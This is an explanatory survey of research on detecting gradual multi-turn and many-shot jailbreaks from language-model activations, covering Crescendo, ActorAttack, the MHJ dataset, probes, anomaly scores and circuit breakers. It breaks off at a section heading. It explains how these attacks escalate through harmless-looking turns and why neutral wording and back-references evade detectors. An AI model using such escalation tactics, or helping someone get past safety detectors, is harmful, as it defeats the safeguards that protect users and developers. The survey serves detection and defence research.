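# Detecting gradual multi-turn and many-shot jailbreaks from activation trajectories

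## What are gradual multi-turn and many-shot jailbreaks, and what is an activation trajectory?

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The best-known jailbreaks fit into one message, such as a role-play instruction or a string of odd characters that a search program has tuned to prevent a refusal. Two other kinds depend on length. In a gradual multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker works toward a harmful aim over several messages, each of which can look harmless. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills a long input with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions and puts the real request at the end. As a model processes text, it computes vectors of numbers called activations. An activation trajectory is an ordered series of these activations. Several research groups have built detectors that track how the activations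 change as the turns or examples accumulate.

### Attacks that unfold over turns

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The model computes each reply from the whole conversation so far, up to a maximum length called the context window. Gradual attacks depend on earlier turns giving meaning to later messages. For example, "why did she do it?" can have a clear meaning at turn six even though it would have had none at turn one.

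*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes the best-known form of this pattern, an attack called Crescendo. The attacker opens with a general question on a related subject, then asks for more about something in the reply, and continues in small steps. A harmless conversation can have the same structure. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must never reveal who commits the murder in a certain detective novel, and it refuses when asked directly. A customer asks first what kinds of plot the author liked, then which characters in this novel the critics found most memorable, then what becomes of the second name on that list, and finally why she did it. None of the four messages asks for the murderer's name, because the chatbot has already given it in the list of characters and the customer only refers back to it.

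Russinovich and colleagues compare the method to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals. They tried ten tasks by hand on chat systems including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with at most four attempts per task, and succeeded at nearly all of them. When a model refused, they often edited the message and sent it again, so the transcript of a successful attack may contain no refusals.

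Such conversations can also be short. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, ran an automated Crescendo attack against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 200 harmful objectives. The 149 successful conversations averaged 3.13 user turns, and the longest had seven. With one point per turn, an average trajectory has only about three points and two steps between them.

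*Derail Yourself* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ActorAttack, which plans its questions in advance, whereas a Crescendo attacker improvises from reply to reply. An attacking model first lists "actors" (people, books, media or social movements) linked to the harmful aim. It chooses one and drafts a chain of questions leading from the actor to the aim, guessing the target's replies, and revises the chain when the real replies differ. In the bookshop example, the customer might begin with the actress who played the murderer in the film. Ren and colleagues capped each conversation at five queries and made up to three attempts per aim, each from a different actor. On average over five models, the attack succeeded for 78.8% of the aims, as judged by GPT-4o. The peer-reviewed version, *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2025), calls the attack ActorBreaker.

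Human attackers are less uniform. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) up to 30 minutes each to break models hardened against jailbreaks. They published the successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a dataset of 537 conversations with 2,912 user prompts, about five per conversation. Most later tests of multi-turn detectors that use human attacks draw on MHJ, and two of its properties affect what can be concluded from those tests.

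MHJ mixes seven tactics, and only "hidden intention streamline", in which individually harmless-seeming turns add up to a harmful request, resembles Crescendo. The others include direct requests and disguised harmful text. More than one turn was necessary in 91.62% of the successful attacks on HarmBench, the standard list of harmful behaviors used in that experiment, but an attack can take several turns without being gradual. A detector may do well on MHJ because many of the dataset's conversations contain one message that is harmful on its face.

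The other is that Li and colleagues removed all the model's replies before release. A researcher who wants to compute activations for a full MHJ conversation has to generate new replies, which may not match the ones the attacker was responding to.

### Many-shot jailbreaks

Researchers at Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. A "shot" is one worked example in the input. Models pick up patterns from these examples without retraining, so a user can show a model three correctly formatted addresses and get the fourth in the same format. A many-shot attacker exploits this by including pairs of harmful questions and compliant answers in the input. According to Russinovich and colleagues, the attack uses over 100 pairs, and it tends to grow stronger as the attacker adds more.

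Users of an ordinary chat website cannot write the assistant's side of the conversation, but an attacker can type out a long imaginary dialogue between a user and a compliant assistant and send it as one message. The software records this as one turn, even if it looks like a hundred to a reader. Li and colleagues also barred their red teamers from writing the assistant's side, and they note that programming interfaces can be less restrictive and may let users edit earlier replies.

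A small experiment suggests that a model's activations may differ little between a conversation split into turns and the same conversation sent as one prompt. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, took five successful Crescendo conversations and passed everything before the final reply to the model as a single user prompt, without the markers that show where the assistant speaks. When they measured how harmful the final reply appeared in the model's activations, the results were nearly identical to those for the original conversations. This is thin evidence, because the experiment covered only five conversations and two versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Even if the activations are similar, the format matters a great deal for a detector that takes one activation per user message,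 because a many-shot prompt gives it only a single point and therefore no movement to measure.

### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. It holds one vector for each token, and each layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write it as h<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup> in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, where l is the layer and i is the token's position. In Llama-3-8B, each activation consists of 4,096 numbers.

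In these models, the activation at a token can depend only on the text up to that point. Researchers often use the last token of a message because its activation can reflect the entire conversation so far. Whether it reflects the relevant part has to be tested.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes on the reply tokens of 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges, and the probes classified more than 99% of held-out tokens correctly. An anomaly score doesn't require examples of attacks. The developer collects activations from ordinary chats and computes, for example, how far a new activation is from their average. A large distance indicates an unusual input. Either method gives a per-prompt score if it takes one prompt and keeps nothing from earlier turns. Similarly, a snapshot probe takes the activation at one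 turn, without the activations that led up to it. Such scores tend to miss gradual attacks.

### Four uses of the word "trajectory"

Authors use "trajectory" for at least four different series of activations, and results for one do not carry over to the others.

Trajectories across user turns match gradual attacks most directly. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) feeds the conversation to the model and takes the activation at the last token of each user message from one middle-to-late layer. This gives a series v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub>, …, v<sub>T</sub>, where T is the number of user turns. The difference v<sub>t</sub> − v<sub>t−1</sub> is the drift at turn t. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which concerns assistants that must not leak private information, builds on similar turn-to-turn changes and calls them "activation velocity".

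The series of activations can also run along a long context. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the harmful question fixed, put 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 harmful examples before it, and record the activation at the final token each time. Their trajectory joins these final-token activations from separate runs. A deployed detector would have only one run, on the prompt the attacker sent, so it would have to track activations across token positions within that run.

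A third series follows the reply token by token as the model writes it. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector of this type, can use evidence that the prompt did not contain, but it can raise an alarm only after the reply has begun.

Finally, many papers follow one prompt through the layers of the model. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tracks how the internal signals change from layer to layer during a single pass. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses the layer at which a harmful signal begins as one of its features. Hu and colleagues cover a grid of layers and token positions. They copied activations from a harmful prompt into the model's run on a matching harmless prompt. This triggered refusal most easily at the tokens just after the harmful word, in the middle layers, and had a weaker effect at the end of the prompt. Their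 detector, SALO, looks for that pattern. These methods all work within one prompt, and none records how a conversation developed. For gradual and many-shot jailbreaks, the relevant changes are those across turns, the context and the reply.

Some trajectories are made of text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of text, instead of activations. *PsychoPass* (2026) traces conversations this way. Anyone with the transcript can compute text embeddings, whereas activations require access to the model's internals.

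### The conversations used in the tests

A detector needs ordinary conversations as well as attacks, and most researchers take these from two collections of real chats. One of them, WildChat, holds logs of people using ChatGPT, with 838,000 conversations according to *Peak + Accumulation* (2026). Sheta and colleagues used 2,000 of them as their benign set. They left out one-turn chats and matched the rest to the MHJ attacks in number of turns, because otherwise a detector could score well just by telling long conversations from short ones. They acknowledge that WildChat contains some real jailbreaks, so a few apparent false alarms may be correct detections.

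LMSYS-Chat-1M is a collection of about a million real conversations with a range of models. Kulkarni took 2,000 in English with at least seven user turns and used them for both classes, labeling a turn adversarial if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged that message. Because the tool judged each message separately, the labels cannot mark a turn that is harmful only in light of earlier ones, so high detection on LMSYS is weak evidence that a detector would catch attacks like Crescendo. The first flagged turn also comes earlier, about a quarter of the way through the conversation, compared with 81% of the way through in the attacks that Kulkarni had another model write.

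Those synthetic conversations have a third label, "pivoting", for turns that steer toward the harmful request without yet making it. SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, includes seven strategies that the other two sources lack, such as role play, topic changes and fallacious arguments. Kulkarni used 500 of its conversations.

### Detection rate, false positives and AUC

A detector gives each conversation a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Suppose four attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign conversations score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The detection rate is the share of attacks above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of benign conversations above it.

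| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Detection rate | Benign conversations flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The AUC (area under the curve, also ROC-AUC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign conversation. In this example, the attack scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUC is 17/20 = 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when a threshold chosen on one set of conversations works badly on another.

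Hu and colleagues set their threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on XSTest, a test set made up mostly of harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, while Kulkarni uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If 10 conversations in 10,000 are attacks, a 2% false positive rate produces about 200 false alarms, or 20 for every real attack.

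The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per conversation. Kulkarni flags a conversation as soon as any turn crosses the threshold, so long conversations have more chances to be flagged. If each benign turn had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, about 18% of benign 20-turn conversations would be flagged.

For gradual attacks, a detector can also be measured by its lead time, the number of turns between its first alarm and the first openly harmful turn. If the first alarm comes at turn 6 and the conversation becomes openly harmful at turn 8, the lead time is two turns. Computing the lead time requires someone to decide which turn was the first openly harmful one, which can be hard in a well-made Crescendo attack.

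## Why do scores computed on one prompt miss these attacks?

Defenses that stop single-message jailbreaks often fail in longer conversations. Scale AI, which released MHJ, reports that human attackers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, against defenses that automated single-turn attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. Per-prompt scores miss these attacks because no single message has to contain the harmful request, and because the harmful material often appears in the model's replies, which a prompt-only score leaves out. If a detector scores the whole history instead, a large amount of harmless text can make a short harmful passage hard to detect.

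### No single message contains the request

Russinovich and colleagues measured how much a model's compliance with a request can depend on earlier messages. They wanted Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. They asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a short history of that word, and then "can you write a paragraph using it?" This model's refusals usually begin with "I" and its agreements with "Sure", so they used the probabilities of those two openings to estimate how likely it was to comply. The estimate was 99.9% after both earlier questions and 17.3% without the first. When the last message named the word instead of saying "it", the estimate fell below 1%, even though the earlier questions had not changed.

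In this example, the vague wording that gets past the model also gets past a per-prompt score, because the last message on its own is an ordinary writing request. The example covers only one mild task on one older model, but many gradual attacks refer back to earlier messages in the same way.

Splitting a harmful request across several messages can change whether an attack succeeds, even when the content stays the same. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) disguised harmful requests with a cipher that replaces harmful words with harmless ones. They sent each request both as one message and split across several. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for split ones, but the two formats often succeeded on different requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and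 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, no attack worked only when split. The sample was small, with 382 hand-labeled cases across eight models.

The same experiment shows that giving a filter the conversation history does not necessarily help. Gibbs and colleagues tested two filters that use a language model to check whether a message is harmful, and counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged any message. NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed 45.5% of the split attacks when it checked each message alone and 62.2% when it had the history. Their own filter missed 5.2% without the history and 17.5% with it. Both filters caught every split attack when they ran on GPT-4, but NeMo then flagged 96.1% of harmless conversations, compared with 2.1% for the other filter. The split attacks were not gradual, and some of their messages contain a harmful word because the pieces include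 the key to the cipher. This may be why checking messages one at a time worked as well as it did.

### Ordinary messages are not anomalies

If every message in an attack is ordinary text, an anomaly score can't detect the attack, because its activations will lie about as far from the average as those of benign messages. Suppose 90% of benign messages lie within 10 units of the average, and so do 90% of the attacker's. A threshold of 10 units then flags a tenth of each group. If the two groups have the same distribution of distances, any other threshold also flags the same fraction of each, so the AUC is 0.5. Collecting more ordinary chats gives a better estimate of the average, but it can't separate groups whose distances are distributed the same way.

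A carefully written attack message might lie closer to the average of normal traffic than many ordinary messages do, since those can include slang, pasted code and angry outbursts. A score based on distance from that average would then rank the attack as safer than those messages.

Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, found a related problem with disguised single prompts. They measured the cosine distance between each disguised prompt's activations and those of a matching benign prompt, averaged over all layers. This distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.22 for one kind of disguise and 0.67 for another. Liu and colleagues conclude that a distance threshold works against the more disruptive disguise but is liable to miss the subtler one, and a gradual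 attacker may not need a disguise.

The activation at the end of a message can also reflect earlier turns, so an anomaly score might flag an unusual conversation even when the latest message is ordinary. This helps only if escalation changes the activations in a way that ordinary conversations do not, which has to be tested separately.

### The harmful text appears in the replies

In a Crescendo attack, each new message builds on the model's previous reply, which *PsychoPass* calls a "foothold". A detector that drops the replies loses the harmful content and whatever words like "it" refer to.

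The attack doesn't have to depend on any one sentence in the model's reply. Russinovich and colleagues fed the model's answer about the swear word back to it one sentence at a time before making the final request. The estimated chance of compliance rose as they included more of the answer. It still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so a filter that looks for one suspicious sentence could miss the buildup. The model's replies can also make its activations look more benign. When Bullwinkel and colleagues hid earlier replies from the model, its activations looked more harmful in some Crescendo conversations, though the effect was much smaller in others.

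Checking the output can catch some attacks that aren't visible in the prompts. In the manual Crescendo tests on Google's Gemini Pro chat service, the model completed all ten tasks, but an output filter flagged two of them.

Some detectors leave out the model's replies on purpose. Sheta and colleagues argue that a detector should act before the model writes anything, because by the time a filter flags a harmful reply, the user may have copied it, and an assistant with access to tools may have run code or changed files. This argument only supports acting before the next reply. A detector could still read the earlier replies without waiting, because they are already in the conversation when a new message arrives.

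### Long inputs can dilute a local signal

Scoring the whole conversation at once, the obvious remedy, risks diluting the evidence of an attack. If the detector averages over all passages, one harmful passage among many harmless ones has little effect on the score.

Liu and colleagues found that averaging activations over tokens sharply reduced probe accuracy even within single prompts. On prompts written to evade the filters of image generators, probes on the average over all tokens had an accuracy of 0.332, roughly 0.6 lower than probes on the last token. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution of the signal. But dilution alone would usually leave a classifier close to guessing, so an accuracy this low may have other causes as well.

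A detector can process the whole conversation without averaging over it. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classifier that encodes each turn separately, then relates the turns to one another with a second module. On 14,038 conversations, it reached an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, of 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems tested, scored 0.07 lower.

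Unlike a gradual attack, a many-shot attack reaches a per-prompt score in full, including a lot of openly harmful text, but its length makes it hard to score. When Russinovich and colleagues rebuilt the attack with 128 examples, the input came to 33,000 tokens, about four times the limit of the standard GPT-4 at the time. A detector with a short input limit has to split such a prompt or pool over it, and pooling can hide the attack if the harmful examples make up only a small share of the text.

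### Sliding a single-prompt detector along a conversation

Sheta and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a single-prompt score performs on conversations. They used GradSafe (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a detector designed for individual prompts. GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect its error on a particular output. Because GradSafe doesn't use activations, the results are only indirect evidence about activation-based detectors.

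GradSafe pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's error on that reply. Xie and colleagues found that, in certain parameters, harmful prompts produce gradients that resemble each other and differ from those of harmless prompts. To find these parameters, they divided the parameters of Llama 2 7B into about 2.5 million rows and columns and kept those whose gradients best separated just two harmful prompts from two harmless ones. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755 on a measure that combines precision and detection rate over all thresholds. Llama Guard, a safety classifier trained on about 10,000 prompts and responses, scored 0.635.

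Sheta and colleagues write the score for a text x as:

S(x) = cos(∇<sub>θ<sub>S</sub></sub> L(x ⊕ t, t), g<sub>unsafe</sub>)

Here t is the reply "Sure", and x ⊕ t is the text followed by that reply. L is the model's error in predicting t, and ∇<sub>θ<sub>S</sub></sub> is the gradient with respect to the selected parameters. g<sub>unsafe</sub> is the average gradient from known harmful prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a higher score means a closer match to the harmful prompts.

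They kept this formula fixed and changed only the text that went into it. They removed the model's replies, leaving the user messages h<sub>1</sub>, …, h<sub>m</sub>. For a window of W turns, the text at turn t (now the turn number) consists of the latest W messages, or fewer near the start:

x<sub>t,W</sub> = join(h<sub>max(1, t−W+1)</sub>, …, h<sub>t</sub>)

The conversation's score is the highest score of any window:

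S<sub>W</sub> = max<sub>1≤t≤m</sub> S(x<sub>t,W</sub>)

With five messages and W = 3, the windows cover message 1, messages 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. With W = 1, the detector scores each message alone and keeps the highest score. A separate full-history version joins all the user messages and scores them once.

The attacks were the 537 MHJ conversations and the 149 successful Crescendo runs against Llama 3.1 8B. The main benign set was the 2,000 WildChat conversations, matched to MHJ in length. A smaller benign set contained 183 synthetic conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on everyday subjects such as cooking and travel.

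#### Real chats are harder than synthetic ones

With three-turn windows, the AUC for distinguishing MHJ attacks from ordinary chats was 0.98 when the chats were synthetic and 0.76 when they came from WildChat. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic data flagged 8.74% of the synthetic chats but 90.85% of the WildChat ones, so a company that used it would flag most of its ordinary users' conversations.

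The two benign sets differ in length as well as realism. Most of the synthetic conversations have only two turns, and a longer conversation has more windows that might score high. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of more realistic content from the effect of length.

#### More context lowered the scores on Llama

All the AUCs below use WildChat as the benign set.

| Attacks and model | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 7 turns | Full history |
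|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| MHJ, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

For the human attacks on Llama, scoring one message at a time worked best. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations, it caught 51% of the attacks, while scoring the full history caught 32%. The one-turn score also did best on "hidden intention streamline", the MHJ tactic closest to Crescendo, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.70 for seven-turn windows. Many of these human attacks apparently contain at least one message that looks suspicious on its own.

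The detector did not pick out successful Crescendo conversations when it scored one turn at a time. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and fell to 0.31 with three-turn windows. It could still recognize openly harmful requests. Another 51 Crescendo runs crashed, and for each of these the researchers had kept only the original objective, stated as a single prompt. Adding them to the successful runs raises the one-turn AUC from 0.502 to 0.586, which implies an AUC of about 0.83 for the 51 open requests alone. The objectives in the two groups differ, but the gap between 0.50 and 0.83 is large.

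Like gradients, Llama Guard 3 fails here. It had a one-turn AUC of 0.14 on the successful Crescendo conversations when given the same user messages. It is designed to judge replies too, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform in normal use.

An AUC of 0.31 means that ordinary chats usually scored as more dangerous than the attacks. After examining the transcripts, Sheta and colleagues point to the neutral, formal wording of the Crescendo messages, whereas WildChat conversations can be emotionally intense, resemble attacks or touch on subjects that content policies restrict. Length may also contribute. The WildChat sample matches MHJ in length, but the Crescendo conversations average only about three user turns, so the maximum is taken over fewer windows. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the full-history version computes one score per conversation and still has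 an AUC of 0.32.

#### How well does dilution explain the results?

Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline on Llama to dilution, in which each additional harmless message changes the gradient and pulls it away from the harmful reference. This explanation fits the results for conversations with seven or more user turns, where the one-turn AUC was 0.86 and the full-history AUC was 0.74, a wider gap than in the whole sample.

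Dilution fits the Crescendo results less well. If harmless text only weakened the signal, attacks would score like benign chats and the AUC would approach 0.5, but it fell to 0.31. Something in the WildChat conversations must push their scores above those of the attacks.

Sheta and colleagues conclude that their dilution explanation does not extend to Qwen. They selected new parameters and built a new reference for Qwen2.5-7B, but every AUC was close to chance, and using the full history gave the best result instead of the worst.

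The reversal is weak evidence against dilution. The 95% confidence intervals for one turn (0.53–0.59) and the full history (0.57–0.62) overlap, and the score has almost no signal to dilute. The AUC also barely changes between one-turn and seven-turn windows. It rises only for the full history, which adds context but also removes the step of taking the maximum over windows. Without that step, long benign chats no longer have several chances to produce a high score, which could account for the improvement. Dilution remains a reasonable explanation for the human attacks on Llama, but the experiment does not isolate it. A cleaner test would keep one harmful message fixed and vary the amount of harmless text around it.

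#### Simple corrections did not help

Sheta and colleagues tried three ways to repair the score, all with three-turn windows.

The first attempt to correct for the surrounding conversation subtracted a contextual baseline or divided by it. The three versions of this correction had AUCs of 0.67, 0.68 and 0.72, below the original 0.76. The correction evidently removed some of the signal of harm along with the context. Trajectory detectors could have the same problem, because measuring drift also involves subtracting an earlier state from a later one. This result is for gradients and does not rule out using drift in activations, but it shows that subtracting the context can make a detector worse.

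Next, they estimated the directions in which benign conversations vary and removed them from the gradient. In a pilot with 120 attacks and 120 benign chats, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Finally, they replaced the reference gradient with one built from multi-turn attacks. That gave an AUC of 0.75 instead of 0.78, but with only 20 conversations per class, the difference means little.

### Sentinel: a snapshot of the whole conversation

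Sentinel, an activation-probing method from Liu and colleagues, did much better on a multi-turn test. It joins the last token's activations from several layers into one vector and passes that to a small classifier. They trained it on 1,000 harmful prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 harmless sentences about home life. With no further training, it correctly classified 97.0% of a mixed set of harmful and benign conversations.

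Sentinel's probes read activations at the last token, so they had access to the accumulated conversation rather than an isolated message. But they used activations from only that one point, without comparing them to earlier ones. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the prompt included the model's replies, which model they used for this test, or what share of the conversations was harmful.

That share affects how impressive 97.0% is. On another of their test sets, Sentinel with Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 84.4%. It caught 99.96% of the harmful texts, and 84.5% of its alarms were correct. A classifier that called everything harmful would get almost the same figures on a set where 84% of the texts are harmful. Sentinel's AUC on this test set was only 0.60.

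The attacks are also a poor match for Crescendo. Liu and colleagues took them from the dataset of Gibbs and colleagues, in which the attacker splits a ciphered request into pieces. They list ChatAlpaca, a collection of ordinary multi-turn conversations in which a user instructs an assistant, as the source of benign dialogues. If all the benign examples came from there, a probe could score well by recognizing the cipher's unusual format, whether or not the hidden request was harmful. Gibbs and colleagues also released harmless requests in the same cipher format, and testing Sentinel on those would show whether it responds to the harm or to the format.

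## What happens to a model's activations as a conversation escalates?

A model's activations drift even in conversations that contain no attack, so tracking a conversation helps a detector only if escalation changes them differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a harmful reply looks more benign in the activations when the model's input includes more of the preceding conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found that attacks become easier to tell from benign conversations in later turns. Both results can be true, because the two groups measured different tokens and used different comparisons.

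### Crescendo against circuit breakers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft investigated why circuit breakers, a strong defense against single-prompt jailbreaks, do poorly against Crescendo. The defense fine-tunes a model so that its activations for harmful text point at right angles to those of the original model, while its activations for harmless text stay much the same. If the model starts to write something harmful, the altered activations should disrupt the output.

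For each of ten harmful objectives, an attacking model ran 20 Crescendo attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 20 on a circuit-breaker version of the same model. Both versions refuse these objectives when asked directly. Each attack could use up to ten turns and withdraw up to ten messages. A judging model scored 64.2% of the attacks on the original model as successful, and 54.2% of those on the circuit-breaker version. Zou and colleagues, who developed circuit breakers, had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that the model was not trained on.

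The 54.2% and 3.8% figures come from different attacks and different judges, so the large gap between them is hard to interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that their judging model did not always agree with their own definition of success. The comparison with the unprotected model is cleaner, and it shows that circuit breakers lowered Crescendo's success rate by only ten percentage points. The effect varied a lot between objectives. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on one and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another, though the rise could be chance with so few attacks.

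To study activations, the researchers ran five attacks by hand on the circuit-breaker version, each with a different objective, so that they could check for themselves whether each one succeeded.

#### One reply, different amounts of history

Each conversation is a series of prompts and replies p<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>, r<sub>n</sub>, where r<sub>n</sub> is the final, harmful reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept r<sub>n</sub> fixed and changed how many of the latest exchanges, k, the model received:

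x<sub>k</sub> = p<sub>n−k+1</sub>, r<sub>n−k+1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>, r<sub>n</sub>

In a four-turn conversation, the model sees only the last question and its answer when k = 1, and the whole conversation when k = 4. The recorded activations cover only the tokens of the final reply, r<sub>n</sub>. The reply is the same for every k, so any change in its activations must come from the text before it.

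A probe then classified each of these tokens as harmful or benign. The probes' accuracies on single-turn exchanges, 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the circuit-breaker version, probably overstate how good the probes are. Bullwinkel and colleagues seem to have split the data by token, so tokens from the same reply could end up in both the training and test sets. They also took the examples from the datasets that Zou and colleagues had used to train the circuit breakers, so the circuit-breaker version had already learned to separate these two groups.

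As the input included more of the earlier exchanges, the probes tended to classify a smaller share of the reply's tokens as harmful in both models. The share usually dropped sharply once the input included one earlier exchange. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which may differ too much from the harmful examples in the training data. With the full history, the activations for the harmful reply were closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones.

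When the researchers replaced the whole history with the objective, stated as a direct request, the harmful share rose considerably in every conversation, even though the reply was the same. The probes classified the reply as harmful after a direct request but mostly missed it after a Crescendo conversation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each Crescendo prompt lacks explicit harmful context, so at every turn the activations stay in a benign region and the model complies. By the end, the conversation contains everything the model needs for a harmful answer, but the activations still look benign.

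Sending the history as a single user prompt barely changed these results. Hiding the model's earlier replies changed them much more in some conversations than in others, and where it changed them little, the user's messages may have had more influence. When the circuit-breaker model answered the single prompts itself, it complied in four cases and refused in the firearms case.

#### Five conversations, shortened afterward

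Bullwinkel and colleagues presented this work as a workshop poster at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They tested five conversations on two versions of one model, which is enough to show that conversation history can change the activations for a harmful reply, but not how often this happens or how large the effect usually is. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may also be responding to some other difference between long conversations and the single-turn exchanges they were trained on.

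The drop between k = 1 and k = 2 could also come from the input becoming coherent again, which alone might change the activations. With k = 1, the model may receive a question like "why did she do it?" and a detailed answer, with no earlier mention of her. With k = 2, the input also includes the previous exchange, which restores the missing context.

The main limit for detection is that the researchers shortened finished conversations instead of following live ones. A detector running at turn two has only the first two turns, before the harmful reply exists. The experiment shows how the earlier conversation affects the activations for the final reply, but it can't show when a live conversation would start to look dangerous, so it gives no estimate of how early a detector could flag one.

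### A direction can change its meaning during a conversation

Many studies measure a concept in a model's activations with a direction, a vector that points from examples without the concept toward examples with it. Projecting an activation onto this vector gives a single number for how far the activation lies along it. Comparing these numbers across turns assumes that the direction represents the same concept at turn ten as at turn one.

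Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this assumption for factual accuracy, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with each possible answer already filled in and trained a classifier on the activation at the answer token. The classifier's score φ should be higher for correct answers a<sup>+</sup> than for incorrect answers a<sup>−</sup>. They summed the difference over all questions q:

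margin = Σ<sub>q</sub> [φ(q, a<sup>+</sup>) − φ(q, a<sup>−</sup>)]

A negative margin means that the incorrect answers look more factual than the correct ones.

In a warm-up test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The margin turned negative within three turns, and a direction for ethics also flipped. The first classifier may have learned only which answer the model was expected to give, so they trained another that also had to work on opposite-day examples. They then replayed two conversations, one about machine consciousness and one in which the assistant makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras.

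The margin stayed roughly the same in both conversations for general science questions, but it flipped for questions about the topic under discussion. The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% with no conversation to zero after the chakras conversation, while accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The activations changed much less when the same kind of content appeared in a clearly fictional story. They also changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, so tests on small models may understate the problem.

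Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations and did not test harmfulness. If harmfulness directions behave the same way, a probe trained on single prompts would be least reliable on the subject the attacker has been discussing. They also found that replaying a conversation written by another model changed the activations in much the same way as a live conversation did, so replayed transcripts may be a reasonable substitute for live ones when testing detectors.

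### Following harmfulness from turn to turn

At each turn, Husieva and Alvarez gave the model only the conversation so far. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with attacks from Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. In X-Teaming, cooperating AI agents plan the attack and then carry it out turn by turn.

The training data came from 100 pairs of goals, one harmful and one benign, on matching topics. Each attack method made 20 attempts per goal, with at most ten turns in each. Husieva and Alvarez calculated a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's message:

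v = mean activation for harmful goals − mean activation for benign goals

They calculated one version from goals stated as single prompts and another from the final turns of multi-turn conversations. They tested on 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from another dataset, chosen to be unlike the training goals.

Early turns separated the two groups weakly, and the AUC was much higher in middle and late turns. The increase was clearest for Crescendo and ActorAttack and for the direction learned from multi-turn conversations. Separation was strongest in middle to late layers. Removing the earlier turns generally lowered the AUC, which suggests that the activation at the end of a message carries information about the conversation before it.

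#### Why the two studies seem to disagree

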